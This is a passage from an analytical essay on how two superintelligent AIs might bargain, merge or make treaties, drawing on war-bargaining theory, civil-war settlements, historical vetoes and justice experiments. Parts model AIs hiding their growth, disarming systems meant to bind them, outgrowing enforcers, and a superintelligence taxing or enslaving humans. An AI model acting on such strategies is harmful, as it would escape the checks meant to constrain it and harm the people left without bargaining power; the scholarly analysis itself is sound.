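A treaty or a partial merger has to survive changes in each side's odds of winning. The table shows what happens in the standing example if A becomes almost certain to win, if the losses from war become small, or if both happen.

| A's chance of winning | War destroys | A expects from war | B expects from war | Highest floor A accepts |
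| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 20% | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 2% | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A floor of 0.25 leaves A with 0.75, which is better than war in the first row but much worse than the 0.97 A would get by fighting in the last row. Unless something has locked the floor in, A will break it. A may not have to fight to do so, since B would accept anything above 0.01. Fearon stresses that a declining party has less reason to fear an attack than the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown.

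If B sees this coming, it may attack first. Fearon and Powell call this preventive war and trace it to a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal in which A promises not to exploit its future strength, but A can't bind itself to keep that promise.

In Powell's model the parties divide a stream of resources, one unit per period, and the winner of a war keeps what is left of the stream for good. If both parties are patient and war always destroys a fraction d of the stream, the declining side fights when its rival's chance of winning rises by more than d/(1 − d). With d at 0.2 that threshold is 0.25, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 is well below it. Powell holds d constant, but in the last row of the table war has also become much less destructive. B can therefore expect 0.08 per period if it fights now, and at most 0.03 per period later if it waits.

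A can try to buy B off while B is still dangerous. The most it can credibly offer is the whole of the present period's unit and 0.03 in each later period. Whether that is enough depends on B's discount factor δ, the value B puts today on one unit in the next period. B accepts only if

(1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.03 is at least 0.08,

which requires δ to be no more than about 0.95. A more patient B fights, although it has only one chance in ten of winning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post, applies the same reasoning to states and sees a significant risk of war in the period before one of them develops superintelligence.

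B's readiness to fight can also help it. If A could wait safely, it would refuse to merge on a floor of 0.25 and come back when it was worth 0.97. But if B will attack unless they merge now, A has to choose between 0.75 from merging and 0.72 from fighting, so it merges. This works only if B notices in time that A is growing, so A has a strong reason to hide its growth.

A could also give up some of its new strength. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by doing this because it avoids an attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too. If war destroys only 2%, A would have to reduce its chance of winning from 0.99 to about 0.77 to make the 0.25 floor self-enforcing again.

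Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will keep the peace and grow, though Germany and Japan were rising when they entered the Second World War. They also criticize other theories linking growth to war for treating growth as something that happens outside the bargain. This second criticism applies here too, since A and B could make A's rate of growth one of the terms.

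### Balanced growth and retaliation

Moorhouse proposes four mechanisms for a deal between the United States and China. In the first, both sides grow in proportion, so neither gains a decisive lead, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast or takes more than its share.

The theory of repeated games gives the condition for this to work. Suppose A gets K per period while it keeps to the terms, G in the one period when it grabs everything, and P in each later period once B retaliates. A keeps to the terms if

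δ is at least (G − K)/(G − P),

where δ is now A's discount factor. With a floor of 0.25, K is 0.75 and G is 1. If retaliation means war at the original odds, P is 0.72, so δ must be at least 0.25/0.28, or about 0.89. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.99 and war destroys only 2%, P is 0.97. Retaliation then leaves A better off than keeping the terms, and no amount of patience will hold it to them.

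Moorhouse therefore adds that each side must be able to observe the other's strength and that no single breach may be decisive. Fearon illustrates the second point with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't deter either from shooting, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

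One way to prevent a decisive breach is for each side to leave itself open to attack. Moorhouse cites the treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles and a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which builds on a similar idea. In the running example, even if A had a 0.99 chance of winning a war, it would respect a floor of 0.25 if the war destroyed at least 24% of the resources. B would need to keep a weapon that could do that much damage, but might lose it under a ban on extortion.

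Moorhouse worries that a side could secretly build what it needs to break away. Powell sees another weakness in the cost of arms, since a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence forever. At the original odds, A gains only 0.03 per period by accepting the 0.25 floor, so it would rather fight if maintaining the balance cost it more than that. Balanced growth can keep A in the agreement for a while, but it needs constant maintenance.

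### Renegotiating in stages

Moorhouse's second mechanism is a deal with an expiry date. The first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years and commit the parties to renegotiate near the end of that period. This limits the damage from a bad deal, and it suits governments that don't know how their own values will change or how much to trust their AI advisers.

A staged agreement does little for a party whose power is declining. Moorhouse notes that the new terms will reflect whatever gap in power has opened by then, and that both sides may race to be stronger when the talks resume. Suppose the first stage gives B 25% of the resources it covers, and B expects to get only 3% of the rest. If the first stage covers 10% of all resources, B can expect about 5% of the total, so it would do better to fight immediately for an expected 8%. The first stage has to cover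 at least 23% of all resources for signing to be better for B than fighting. Staging makes more sense when neither side knows which will be stronger at the next round.

### Systems that bind their owner

Each side could also give up the ability to change its mind by handing certain decisions to an AI that always retaliates against a breach, even when retaliating no longer benefits that side. Moorhouse compares this to Dead Hand, a mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, but expects that an AI could match its response to the size of the breach.

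A could also install the same kind of system to destroy some of its own resources if it violates B's floor. If A has a 0.99 chance of winning a war that destroys little, it gains 0.22 by breaking a floor of 0.25, so the system must be able to destroy more than that. If A later controls ten times as many resources, the penalty must also grow tenfold. A false alarm would be very damaging, and A has a strong incentive to find a way to disarm the system as A becomes more capable.

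B also has to be sure that the system does what A claims. Moorhouse admits that the problem of observation remains, since one side must now inspect the other's commitment system instead of its army. A and B face the same problem when they check a successor, though a system with one narrow task should be easier to check than an agent that will run everything. But they check a successor before giving up their power, while B would have to keep checking this system for as long as A kept growing.

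### An enforcer the parties build together

The last mechanism is an impartial military force, built by both sides and controlled by AIs bound to uphold the deal. Moorhouse says that in the past, any body strong enough to police great powers would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. He thinks capture may be less of a problem with AIs in control, because the two sides would design the AIs' motivations together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify. This is one answer to Dai's question of who could be the trusted third party once only two blocs remain.

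Once such an enforcer is running, it compels A to respect the floor, as a court would, even if A no longer wants to, so the floor no longer has to be self-enforcing. But A has to agree to build the enforcer, and will do so only if it expects to get at least 0.72. The enforcer therefore can't guarantee B more than 0.28, minus whatever it uses up in running. If it uses up 0.05 of the unit, the limit falls to 0.23.

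Like a smart contract, the enforcer also upholds whatever terms the parties gave it, including any that B accepted under threat of war. They could give it the power to strike out unfair terms, but A would count that against the deal before agreeing. So the enforcer can preserve, but not correct, the balance of power that existed when the parties built it.

While the enforcer is being built, only the existing balance of power holds the parties to their terms. If war stays as destructive as it is now, A will tolerate a floor of 0.25 until its chance of winning passes about 0.94. The enforcer must be strong enough to restrain A before then, and sooner still if war is also becoming less destructive.

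A surprise attack during construction is another danger. Suppose A would win with probability 0.98 if it struck first but only 0.70 if B did. If war destroys a fifth of the resources, A needs at least 0.78 of the original total to be willing to wait, and B needs at least 0.24. These shares add up to more than 1, so no division would stop both from attacking. Small, matched steps would help here as well, because neither side would hand over enough at once to make an attack tempting.

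The enforcer is a merged agent with a narrow job. A and B have to verify it and keep its objective stable, just as they would with a full successor. Because A and B survive, B can still report a breach, and they won't necessarily lose everything if the enforcer's design contains a mistake. But A may outgrow the enforcer. If war destroys only 2%, the enforcer must be strong enough to keep A's chance of winning below about 0.77 however much A expands.

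Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work, though he is "more hopeful than not". He notes that they can support one another, but that human leaders may reject the most promising ones as too strange or untested. In the running example, the best combination is probably to rely on retaliation for as long as it can hold A to the terms, and to build the enforcer in the meantime.

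### Restraint without an agreement

Thompson argues that self-interest may restrain a far stronger AI even if it has promised nothing. In his model, a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own to make paperclips. If humans can credibly punish theft, the AI trades with them. If they can't, but can flee to a rival AI, the first AI takes less so that they will stay.

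If humans can't flee either, the AI still has a stake in what they produce. It can tax them at a steady rate, or it can steal everything now and get little later, because people who have lost everything produce less. Suppose stealing brings in 100 units of zinc in the first year and 10 a year after that, while taxing brings in 40 every year. The AI taxes if its discount factor is at least (100 − 40)/(100 − 10), or about 0.67. This is the same condition as for balanced growth, except that the fall in human output, rather than retaliation, deters the AI from stealing. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to tax.

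In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and offer more only if the AI pays in advance. If the extra zinc is worth 50 to the AI and the next-best use of its time is worth 45, it will pay as long as it values later deliveries at 90% or more of their full worth. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if sanctions, exit and patience all fail.

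In Thompson's model, humans survive because they produce something the AI would rather not make for itself. He argues that even an AI that was better at mining zinc would leave the work to them, because its computing power would have more valuable uses. But the AI might also find a more valuable use for the land and energy that humans depend on, and then it would gain by taking them and giving up the zinc. The model also doesn't guarantee humans a decent share, because the AI leaves them only what keeps them productive, and Thompson accepts that this is compatible with slavery.

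In the running example, A and B are fighting over resources that already exist, so B can't protect its share by refusing to produce. If B could make something that A valued and couldn't make with as few resources, then even without a treaty, A would have a reason to keep B alive and working. A full merger would end that protection too.

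## Treaties, constitutions and peace settlements made without a court over them

States and rebel armies have often made agreements that no court could enforce, and political scientists have studied which of them lasted. The closest human parallel to a value handshake is a negotiated end to a civil war. The two sides give up their armies and live under one government, which then controls the force that either side would need to defend the agreement.

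### Civil wars and the moment of disarmament

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 20% of civil wars. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (1997) attributes the difference to what each kind of settlement requires of the armies. States keep theirs, so if the enemy cheats they can usually go back to fighting from much the same position. The sides in a civil war have to disband or combine their forces, and while they do so neither can punish a breach or survive an attack. They may therefore be too afraid to sign a settlement even when they agree on every political question.

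Small, matched steps would help A and B during a gradual merger, but Walter doubts they are enough in a civil war. Both armies must eventually disappear, and a side that means to cheat can wait until the other is defenceless. She adds that even a disarmament plan that is 95% safe may be too risky for the people who must carry it out. If the floor were 0.25, A would also refuse those odds, because it would need to be at least 96% sure of success.

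Walter tested her theory on 41 civil wars, only 17 of which led to serious peace talks. She counted a settlement as successful if both sides negotiated it while they could still fight, the opposition survived as an organised group, and the peace lasted at least five years. A guarantee was an outside power's promise to protect the sides while they carried out the terms. Guarantees ranged from a leader's public pledge to a force of 10,000 or more soldiers. All six negotiations with a guarantee succeeded, but only two of the eleven without one did.

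The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit her explanation. The parties there had no organised armies of their own to disband, and they could buy the loyalty of Colombia's generals and Yemen's tribes. Whether talks succeeded had little to do with whether the sides had a mediator, belonged to different ethnic groups or could easily divide what they were fighting over, but a military stalemate made success more likely.

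Outside powers may have offered guarantees where peace was coming anyway. Walter replies that negotiators often settled the political questions and then stalled over security. In Uganda in 1985, the government and the rebels agreed to share power and form a joint army. Britain and Canada declined to send peacekeepers, and the two sides never carried out the agreement. This is good evidence that the parties wanted protection, but it doesn't show that the guaranteed deals would have been as likely to fail as the others without the guarantees.

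The perfect record also depends on how Walter classifies two cases. Chad's 1979 accord promised an African peacekeeping force that did not arrive on time, and she puts Chad among the wars without a guarantee. She counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. The table shows how much these two decisions matter. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if guarantees made no difference.

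| Way of counting the 17 negotiations | Successes with a guarantee | Successes without one | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walter's | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 | 1 in 442 |
| Chad's missing force counts as a guarantee | 6 of 7 | 2 of 10 | 1 in 75 |
| Lebanon's 1976 agreement also counts as a failure | 5 of 7 | 2 of 10 | 1 in 19 |

Guarantees still look valuable in the bottom row, but the evidence is much weaker.

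Five years is also a short test for a promise to a weaker party. Walter's method counts Sudan's Addis Ababa agreement of 1972 as a success, though it collapsed after eleven years. The agreement gave the south a regional government with its own revenue and divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. The only outside guarantee was the word of Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, who lost his throne in 1974. In 1983 Sudan's president, Jaafar Nimeiri, broke up the southern region, and a second civil war began that lasted until 2005.

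Zimbabwe's 1979 settlement set an explicit floor for white Rhodesians, who made up a few per cent of the population but received 20% of the seats in the lower house of parliament. The constitution protected those seats for seven years, and parliament abolished them in 1987, so the floor lasted about as long as its terms required. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel movements, had already seen the limits of such guarantees. In 1977 he told an interviewer that he would rather control the army and have no seats in parliament than win a majority while his opponents kept the army.

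### Power sharing as a substitute for an enforcer

Walter found that a settlement needed a weaker outside guarantee if it left each side with more power. Sudan's settlement had detailed terms and the weakest guarantee in her study. Lebanon's 1958 agreement did little more than divide four cabinet posts, and 14,000 American troops backed it. But even generous terms failed without any guarantee. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo, who had tried to secede, an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas. The Ibo leaders still feared a massacre and refused.

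In a later book, *Committing to Peace*, Walter extends the data to 1992 and argues that the sides carry out a settlement when they have both an outside security guarantee and a guaranteed share in the first postwar government. *Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024), a review of the field, reports that researchers have since also studied ways to make the sides lose more if they cheat on a ceasefire, and broad reforms that serve as a kind of insurance.

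The best-known case for power sharing is Hartzell and Hoddie's *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), a study of 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They distinguished four things that rivals can share or divide: political office, territory, military command and economic resources. They used survival analysis to estimate how each feature of a settlement changes the risk that peace will break down at any given time. Their book *Crafting Peace* (2007) concludes that the strongest settlements share or divide all four.

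This suggests that B should ask for several kinds of protection, such as a share of the resources, control over some of the machinery and a say in the merged agent's decisions. If A got around one, B would still have the others. But a settlement with many provisions may last only because the parties were already serious about peace when they wrote it.

The same doubt applies to the effect of keeping promises. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) examined 16 peace agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace had significantly better prospects where the sides fully carried out those terms. Doing so may have reassured both sides, but sides planning another war would also have been less likely to do it.

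Later studies have reached conflicting results. *Rethinking models of civil war settlement* repeats an earlier study by Hartzell and colleagues with different data and looks only at settlements that had already lasted six months. It finds that territorial autonomy matters much less than in the earlier study, while outside guarantors still strongly predict stability. Fontana and Yakinthou repeated the analysis from *Crafting Peace* with a new dataset of agreements from 1989 to 2016 and found that commissions, which earlier studies had overlooked, matter in the long term.

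Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of “Peace through Power-sharing”*, are more sceptical. They find that the outcome of a war determines whether the parties share power afterwards, and that power-sharing rules don't prevent renewed fighting. If they are right, the rules reflect each side's strength and add little protection. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* argues that earlier studies paid too little attention to reverse causation. Governments often share power because they fear a war, so power sharing can look dangerous even where it helps.

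Outside involvement is also hard to separate from power sharing. According to FIIA (2017), a Finnish research institute, outside mediators now promote power sharing as standard practice, and the United Nations keeps an expert on it in its mediation team. Few recent settlements therefore show what power sharing achieves without outside involvement. *Power Sharing*, a study of ethnic conflict, distinguishes formal rules from what governments do, because a group may have a constitutional right to office but never receive it.

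Even a deal that works may protect only the people who made it. *Peace for our time* argues that power sharing doesn't reduce violence beyond the few groups that sign. Colombia's 1958 settlement divided political posts equally between the Liberal and Conservative parties and alternated the presidency between them. It ended the war between the two parties, but it shut everyone else out of office, and left-wing guerrillas began a new war in the 1960s. A value handshake could likewise work for A and B but leave third parties, including the people who built the two AIs, with nothing.

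Instead of merging, the sides could divide the territory. *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* finds that after civil wars between rival national movements, partition is more likely to preserve peace than a single state or regional autonomy. Walter's theory also implies that partition should help, because each side keeps its army. Yet only one of the seven separatist wars in her data ended in a settlement, and that settlement, in Sudan, kept the country together. She suspects that governments refuse to give up territory because that would invite other challengers.

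### Ceasefires between states

States that stop fighting each other usually remain separate and armed, so a ceasefire is a better guide to a treaty between A and B than to a merger. *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2003) examines how long peace lasted after international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. It finds that strong agreements made peace last longer, even after allowing for the cost of the war, how decisively it ended and the relative strength of the two sides. The useful terms included demilitarised zones, explicit outside guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions to settle disputes.

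A ceasefire depends on each side's threat to fight back. *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) argues that this threat keeps the peace only if lasting peace is worth more to each side than a sudden attack, each can detect a breach in time to respond, and accidents don't set off a cycle of retaliation. Traditional peacekeepers are too few and too lightly armed to stop a determined army, but they can slow a surprise attack and establish who fired first. A government can also complain to them about a minor incident, which lets it respond without shooting back or looking weak.

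These modest powers don't require a body strong enough to compel A and B. Under a treaty, the two AIs could set up a joint monitor to watch the resources along their border and investigate alleged breaches. The monitor would help B only while B could still retaliate. Fortna reports the political scientist Suzanne Werner's finding that changes in relative strength after a war are the most important reason it resumes. That fits the shifting-power argument about A's growth.

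Peacekeepers or observers have gone to almost three-quarters of the pairs of states that have fought since the Second World War. Fortna finds that peacekeeping significantly improves the chance that peace will last, once she allows for peacekeepers' tendency to go where peace is most fragile. Without that adjustment, the figures show that war is much more likely to resume where they are present. Her *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* reaches the same conclusion about civil wars.

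In *Peace Time*, Fortna also finds that states put more effort into agreements when peace is hardest to keep. If she has not fully measured how dangerous those situations were, her results may understate the value of strong terms. They could overstate it if states write strong terms only when both already intend to keep them. Her results show that outside help isn't necessary for peace between states, whereas Walter thinks it nearly always is in civil wars. The most likely reason for the difference is that states keep their armies, which A and B would give up in a value handshake.

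### The balance of free and slave states

A constitution has to bind even the government it creates, but most fail fairly soon. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of 16 years. If the risk of failure were constant, about one in nine would last 50 years and one in 76 would last a century. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* estimates that more than half of all constitutions don't last 20 years.

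The American states first united under the Articles of Confederation, which created a national government that could hardly enforce its measures or raise money. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast describe how states neglected their obligations when it suited them. The Constitution of 1787 gave the national government more power, which made it more useful to the states but also more dangerous to any group that lost control of it.

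Slaveholders in the South were one such group. The political scientist Barry Weingast (2002), in *Institutions and Political Commitment*, argues that they would not have joined the United States without protection for slavery. The Constitution gave them several guarantees. For example, it required compensation when the government took private property, and it counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in the House of Representatives. Weingast thinks that all of these guarantees together would not have stopped a national majority opposed to slavery.

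In his account, an informal rule about the Senate, where every state has two seats, protected the slaveholders. By 1796 there were eight free states and eight slave states, and Congress then admitted new states in pairs until 1850. As long as the numbers were equal, the senators from either section could block national legislation, so the slaveholders didn't have to trust the North's intentions, and most northern politicians saw little point in attacking slavery.

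The balance failed because the two sections grew at different rates. Immigration increased the North's population from the mid-1840s, and rising prices for enslaved people made slavery unprofitable in the western territories where new slave states would have had to form. Democratic leaders tried to admit Kansas as a slave state but failed. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed, but he could not bind the next president to that promise. He also opposed slavery's expansion, which ended any hope of restoring the balance. After he won the election of 1860, eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

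B would face something similar if its veto depended on keeping pace with A. A veto written into the rules would not have lapsed when the North grew, though a stronger North might have changed the rules. The legal scholar Levinson (2011) asks why an institution that secures a promise should be more stable than the promise. Weingast's answer is that the institution is stable only if all the powerful groups do better by keeping it. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, add that a constitution lasts better if it lowers the stakes of politics and makes it clear to citizens when officials have broken the rules, so that citizens can resist together.

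This arrangement failed enslaved people most. They had no vote and no part in the bargain, and the South's veto helped keep them in slavery for decades. Weingast writes that successful constitutions protect "interests with the power to disrupt the constitution". Slaveholders had that power, but most enslaved people did not. The guarantee lasted for two generations, and its collapse was catastrophic for the side that had relied on it. The war that followed secession killed about 750,000 people and led to the emancipation of four million, according to Grodzins and Moss in *US Secession*.

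Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that apart from slavery, American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, and that it became so again after the Civil War, but only "for white males". Self-enforcement is therefore a poor test of fairness, since an agreement can be stable because those it harms are too weak to upset it. A value handshake that ignored humans, or any other minds without bargaining power, could be stable for the same reason.

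Weingast's explanation is persuasive, but it rests on the history of one country, which he developed the theory to explain. He also describes his manuscript as incomplete and some of its arguments as tentative. The dates are another difficulty, because he treats the Compromise of 1850 as preserving the balance rule, yet it admitted California as a free state without a matching slave state. The South then stayed in the Union for another decade without equal numbers in the Senate.

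### The Polish veto and the Security Council veto

In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, the liberum veto let any single deputy end a session of the parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything that session had passed. The nobles who sat in the Sejm saw the veto as a defence of their equality and their freedom from royal power. In 1652, Władysław Siciński became the first deputy to end a session with the veto, when he objected to extending the proceedings. Historians count about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third of which passed no laws. Only one session succeeded during the three-decade reign of Augustus III.

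The theory of vetoes predicts that a holdout will demand payment from the other members, but in Poland foreign governments often paid deputies to use the veto. Russia and Prussia wanted a weak neighbour, and the default after a veto was that the state did nothing. That default was also far too broad, because an objection to one measure cancelled all the others. If the veto had applied only to the disputed measure, a bribed deputy could have blocked much less. B's delegate could be open to similar offers if a third AI wanted the merged agent paralysed.

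The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league that decided by majority, and a confederated Sejm abolished the liberum veto in the constitution of May 3, 1791. But Russia had guaranteed the veto by treaty in 1768. It invaded in 1792, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. Russia, the outside guarantor, enforced the veto because the veto was ruining the country. Competition for power among great noble families and a series of destructive wars also contributed to the collapse.

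The United Nations gave a veto to its strongest members. The Security Council has fifteen members and needs nine votes to act, but any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a non-procedural decision. Smaller states objected when they negotiated the Charter in San Francisco in 1945, but the great powers made clear that there would be no organisation without the veto.

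The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, shows why the great powers' membership was in doubt. The League's main bodies normally required unanimity, but a state's own vote didn't count in reports on disputes to which it was a party. In February 1933 the League's Assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that rejected Japan's claims in Manchuria. Japan cast the only opposing vote, which could not block the report, and announced its withdrawal from the League the next month. No permanent member has ever left the UN. With only one UN to study, it is hard to tell whether this is because of the veto, nuclear weapons or the other benefits of membership.

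This veto would satisfy A's condition for signing, but only by exempting A from the rules. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven members of the Council voted for a resolution deploring the attack, and Russia vetoed it. The weaker members can block action only as a group, since seven of the fifteen have to withhold their votes. The permanent members can keep their veto indefinitely, because any amendment to the Charter needs all five to ratify it.

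The Security Council's veto has kept powerful states inside an agreement but given weaker ones little protection from them. The liberum veto protected every deputy, and the state stopped working as a result. A veto for B would need to be narrow enough for A to accept and hard for anyone else to buy.

### Treaties signed under force

International law has a rule against coerced agreements, similar to the rule on duress in contract law. For centuries, it treated a treaty as valid even if one side had imposed it by war. Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties now makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

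On paper, Article 52 gives the victim more protection than contract law does. The treaty is void from the start, and the victim can still object after complying with it for years. But the Convention doesn't let anyone strike out the coerced terms and keep the rest. Article 52 would therefore help B no more than a court that could only cancel the agreement.

The rule also has limits. At the conference that drafted the Convention, a group of mainly developing countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western states resisted, and the conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration instead of changing the article. The Convention also allows for terms imposed on an aggressor in line with the Charter, so someone must decide who the aggressor was, usually while each side is blaming the other.

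States have seldom managed to use Article 52. The Convention sends disputes about it to non-binding conciliation unless the states have agreed to go to court. The International Court of Justice has never struck down a treaty on this ground. It considered the principle in 1973, in a fishing dispute with the United Kingdom in which Iceland suggested that it had accepted a 1961 agreement under pressure from the Royal Navy. The court agreed that modern law makes a treaty concluded under the threat or use of force void, but it rejected Iceland's charge as vague and unsupported by evidence. Iceland had presented no evidence because it refused to take part in the case.

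A victor can hold a strong position even when it plainly used force to get an agreement. In 1999, after 78 days of NATO bombing, Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. Lawyers have argued about whether Article 52 made that agreement void, but no court annulled it, and three NATO members had vetoes in the Security Council.

States have sometimes disowned a coerced settlement once power has shifted. In 1938, under threat of a German invasion, Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland on terms that Germany, Italy, Britain and France had agreed in Munich. West Germany and Czechoslovakia declared the Munich Agreement void in a 1973 treaty, 28 years after Germany's defeat in the Second World War had returned the territory to Czechoslovakia. Two superintelligences would need their rule against coercion to work while the coercing side was still stronger.

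### How far the comparison holds

States and rebel armies can't read each other's intentions. The belligerents Walter studied refused to disarm because no promise could show what the other side would do later. If A and B could verify a successor's objective before handing anything over, they might not need an outside guarantor, and her results would have little bearing on them. If they could not verify it or rule out hidden copies, they would be in much the same position as those belligerents.

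Human settlements also never merge the parties completely. Southern Sudanese soldiers could take up arms again in 1983, and the slave states still had governments and militias they could use to secede. A party that can still fight makes peace less secure, but it also gives the other side a reason to keep its word. After a completed value handshake, no separate party remains, so B would have to get everything right in advance, which no civil-war settlement has had to do.

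There are few relevant cases. Only 11 of Walter's 41 wars had talks without a guarantee, and the Senate balance, the liberum veto and the Security Council are one case each. Many of the parties also cared about honour, religion or the fate of their children, which the standing example leaves out. People who fear annihilation may reject a small risk that an AI with linear utility would accept.

The settlements were not assigned at random either, so guarantors may choose easy cases, as Walter's critics could argue, or hard ones, as Fortna found for peacekeepers. Studies that look only at signed agreements also miss the wars in which the weaker side never received an offer. In 24 of Walter's 41 wars, the two sides held no serious talks, and all 24 ended in victory for one side.

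## Experiments with people and with language models

Experimenters, unlike historians of peace settlements, can choose the terms and change one thing at a time. But they also pay out the winnings and enforce the rules, so the people and AI systems they study have an adjudicator, which A and B would lack.

### Choosing a rule for sharing income

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Each group chose a rule for sharing income before its members knew who would be rich and who would be poor. The table shows the results of applying the four rules on offer to a practice problem from the experiment, in which the students compared four distributions of yearly income. The results assume that the five income classes in each distribution are the same size.

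| Rule | Highest income | Lowest income | Average income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise the average | $32,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| Maximise the average, with a floor of $13,000 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| Maximise the average, with at most $15,000 between richest and poorest | $28,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
| Maximise the lowest income | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

The first rule is Harsanyi's and the last is Rawls's. The second resembles the rule of a merged agent that maximises a weighted sum subject to a floor, except that it weights everyone equally. In this problem, the floor raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by only $400. Switching to Rawls's rule would raise the lowest income by another $1,000 and lower the average by another $3,000.

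The students first read about the rules and passed a test on them. In most versions, each student then chose a rule alone in four practice rounds, drew a slip that assigned an income class, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also listed what that class would have received under the other rules. Then the group discussed the rules and voted by secret ballot, and in most sessions the vote had to be unanimous. If the group couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. The students hadn't seen the distributions that would decide their final pay, so they couldn't work out which rule would pay best.

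Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 chose to maximise the average income with a floor, ten chose to maximise the average alone, and one chose to maximise the lowest income. Another seven groups failed to agree on a rule, all of them in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly told groups to stop talking and vote after five minutes. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw.

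The students wanted nobody to go hungry, but they also wanted people to have a reason to work and a chance to get rich. One group chose equal pay instead, because its members thought that five people could trust one another to work hard. They said they would never choose that rule for a country of fifty million.

The floor rule had an advantage over the other rules because a group could set the floor wherever it liked. A floor of zero gives the same result as maximising the average, and the highest possible floor gives the same result as maximising the lowest income. The vote therefore shows that most groups rejected both extremes, but not that they agreed on how much protection the poorest should have.

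The stakes were also very small. In the practice rounds, a difference of $3,000 in income was worth 30 cents. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the choice feel more serious by widening the gap between high and low incomes, or by giving students a $40 credit they could lose. They also ran a version that never mentioned justice, in case the word was prompting students to act fairly. The totals above include all these versions.

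People have little selfish reason to insure themselves against losing 30 cents, so the students were probably imagining real incomes or thinking about fairness. An AI with linear utility and no concern for fairness would have voted to maximise the average.

### Why people protect the worst-off

Other experiments have found more support for Rawls's rule. Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020), in *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, asked people online to choose between pairs of hypothetical income distributions, each covering at least seven people. They favoured distributions in which the poorest person had more, which is consistent with Rawls's rule. But they compared only two distributions at a time, while Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups could choose a general rule and set their own floor. People who want the poorest person to have more may not want to maximise that person's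 income regardless of how much everyone else loses.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 2,508 participants to see which principles people would choose for an AI. In the basic task, participants gathered wood in an online game where some players' fields had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should increase the group's total harvest or help the players with the worst fields.

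Participants who didn't know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew it. They were also more likely to stand by such a choice on reflection. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the difference to greater concern for fairness and rule out political views and attitudes to risk as explanations.

These participants' choices are poor evidence that a cautious AI would agree to terms behind a veil of uncertainty. The AI might agree as a form of insurance, but the participants seem to have acted from a different motive. They also didn't have to defend their choice against a stronger player who wanted to break the agreement.

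### Working under the chosen rule

In 28 of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions, the students went on to work under a rule. Eighteen groups had chosen their own rule, and the experimenters imposed a floor of $9,900 a year on the other ten. Over three rounds, the students corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. They hadn't known what the task would be when they learned about the rules, so they couldn't predict who would earn most. After each round, the experimenters taxed students who had earned more than the floor and topped up those who had earned less.

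The taxpayers did not turn against the rule, although the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that people are entitled to what they earn suggests they might. Among 105 students who worked under a floor, 68 ranked it the best rule before they began and 66 at the end. Taxpayers were about as satisfied after the last round as before the first.

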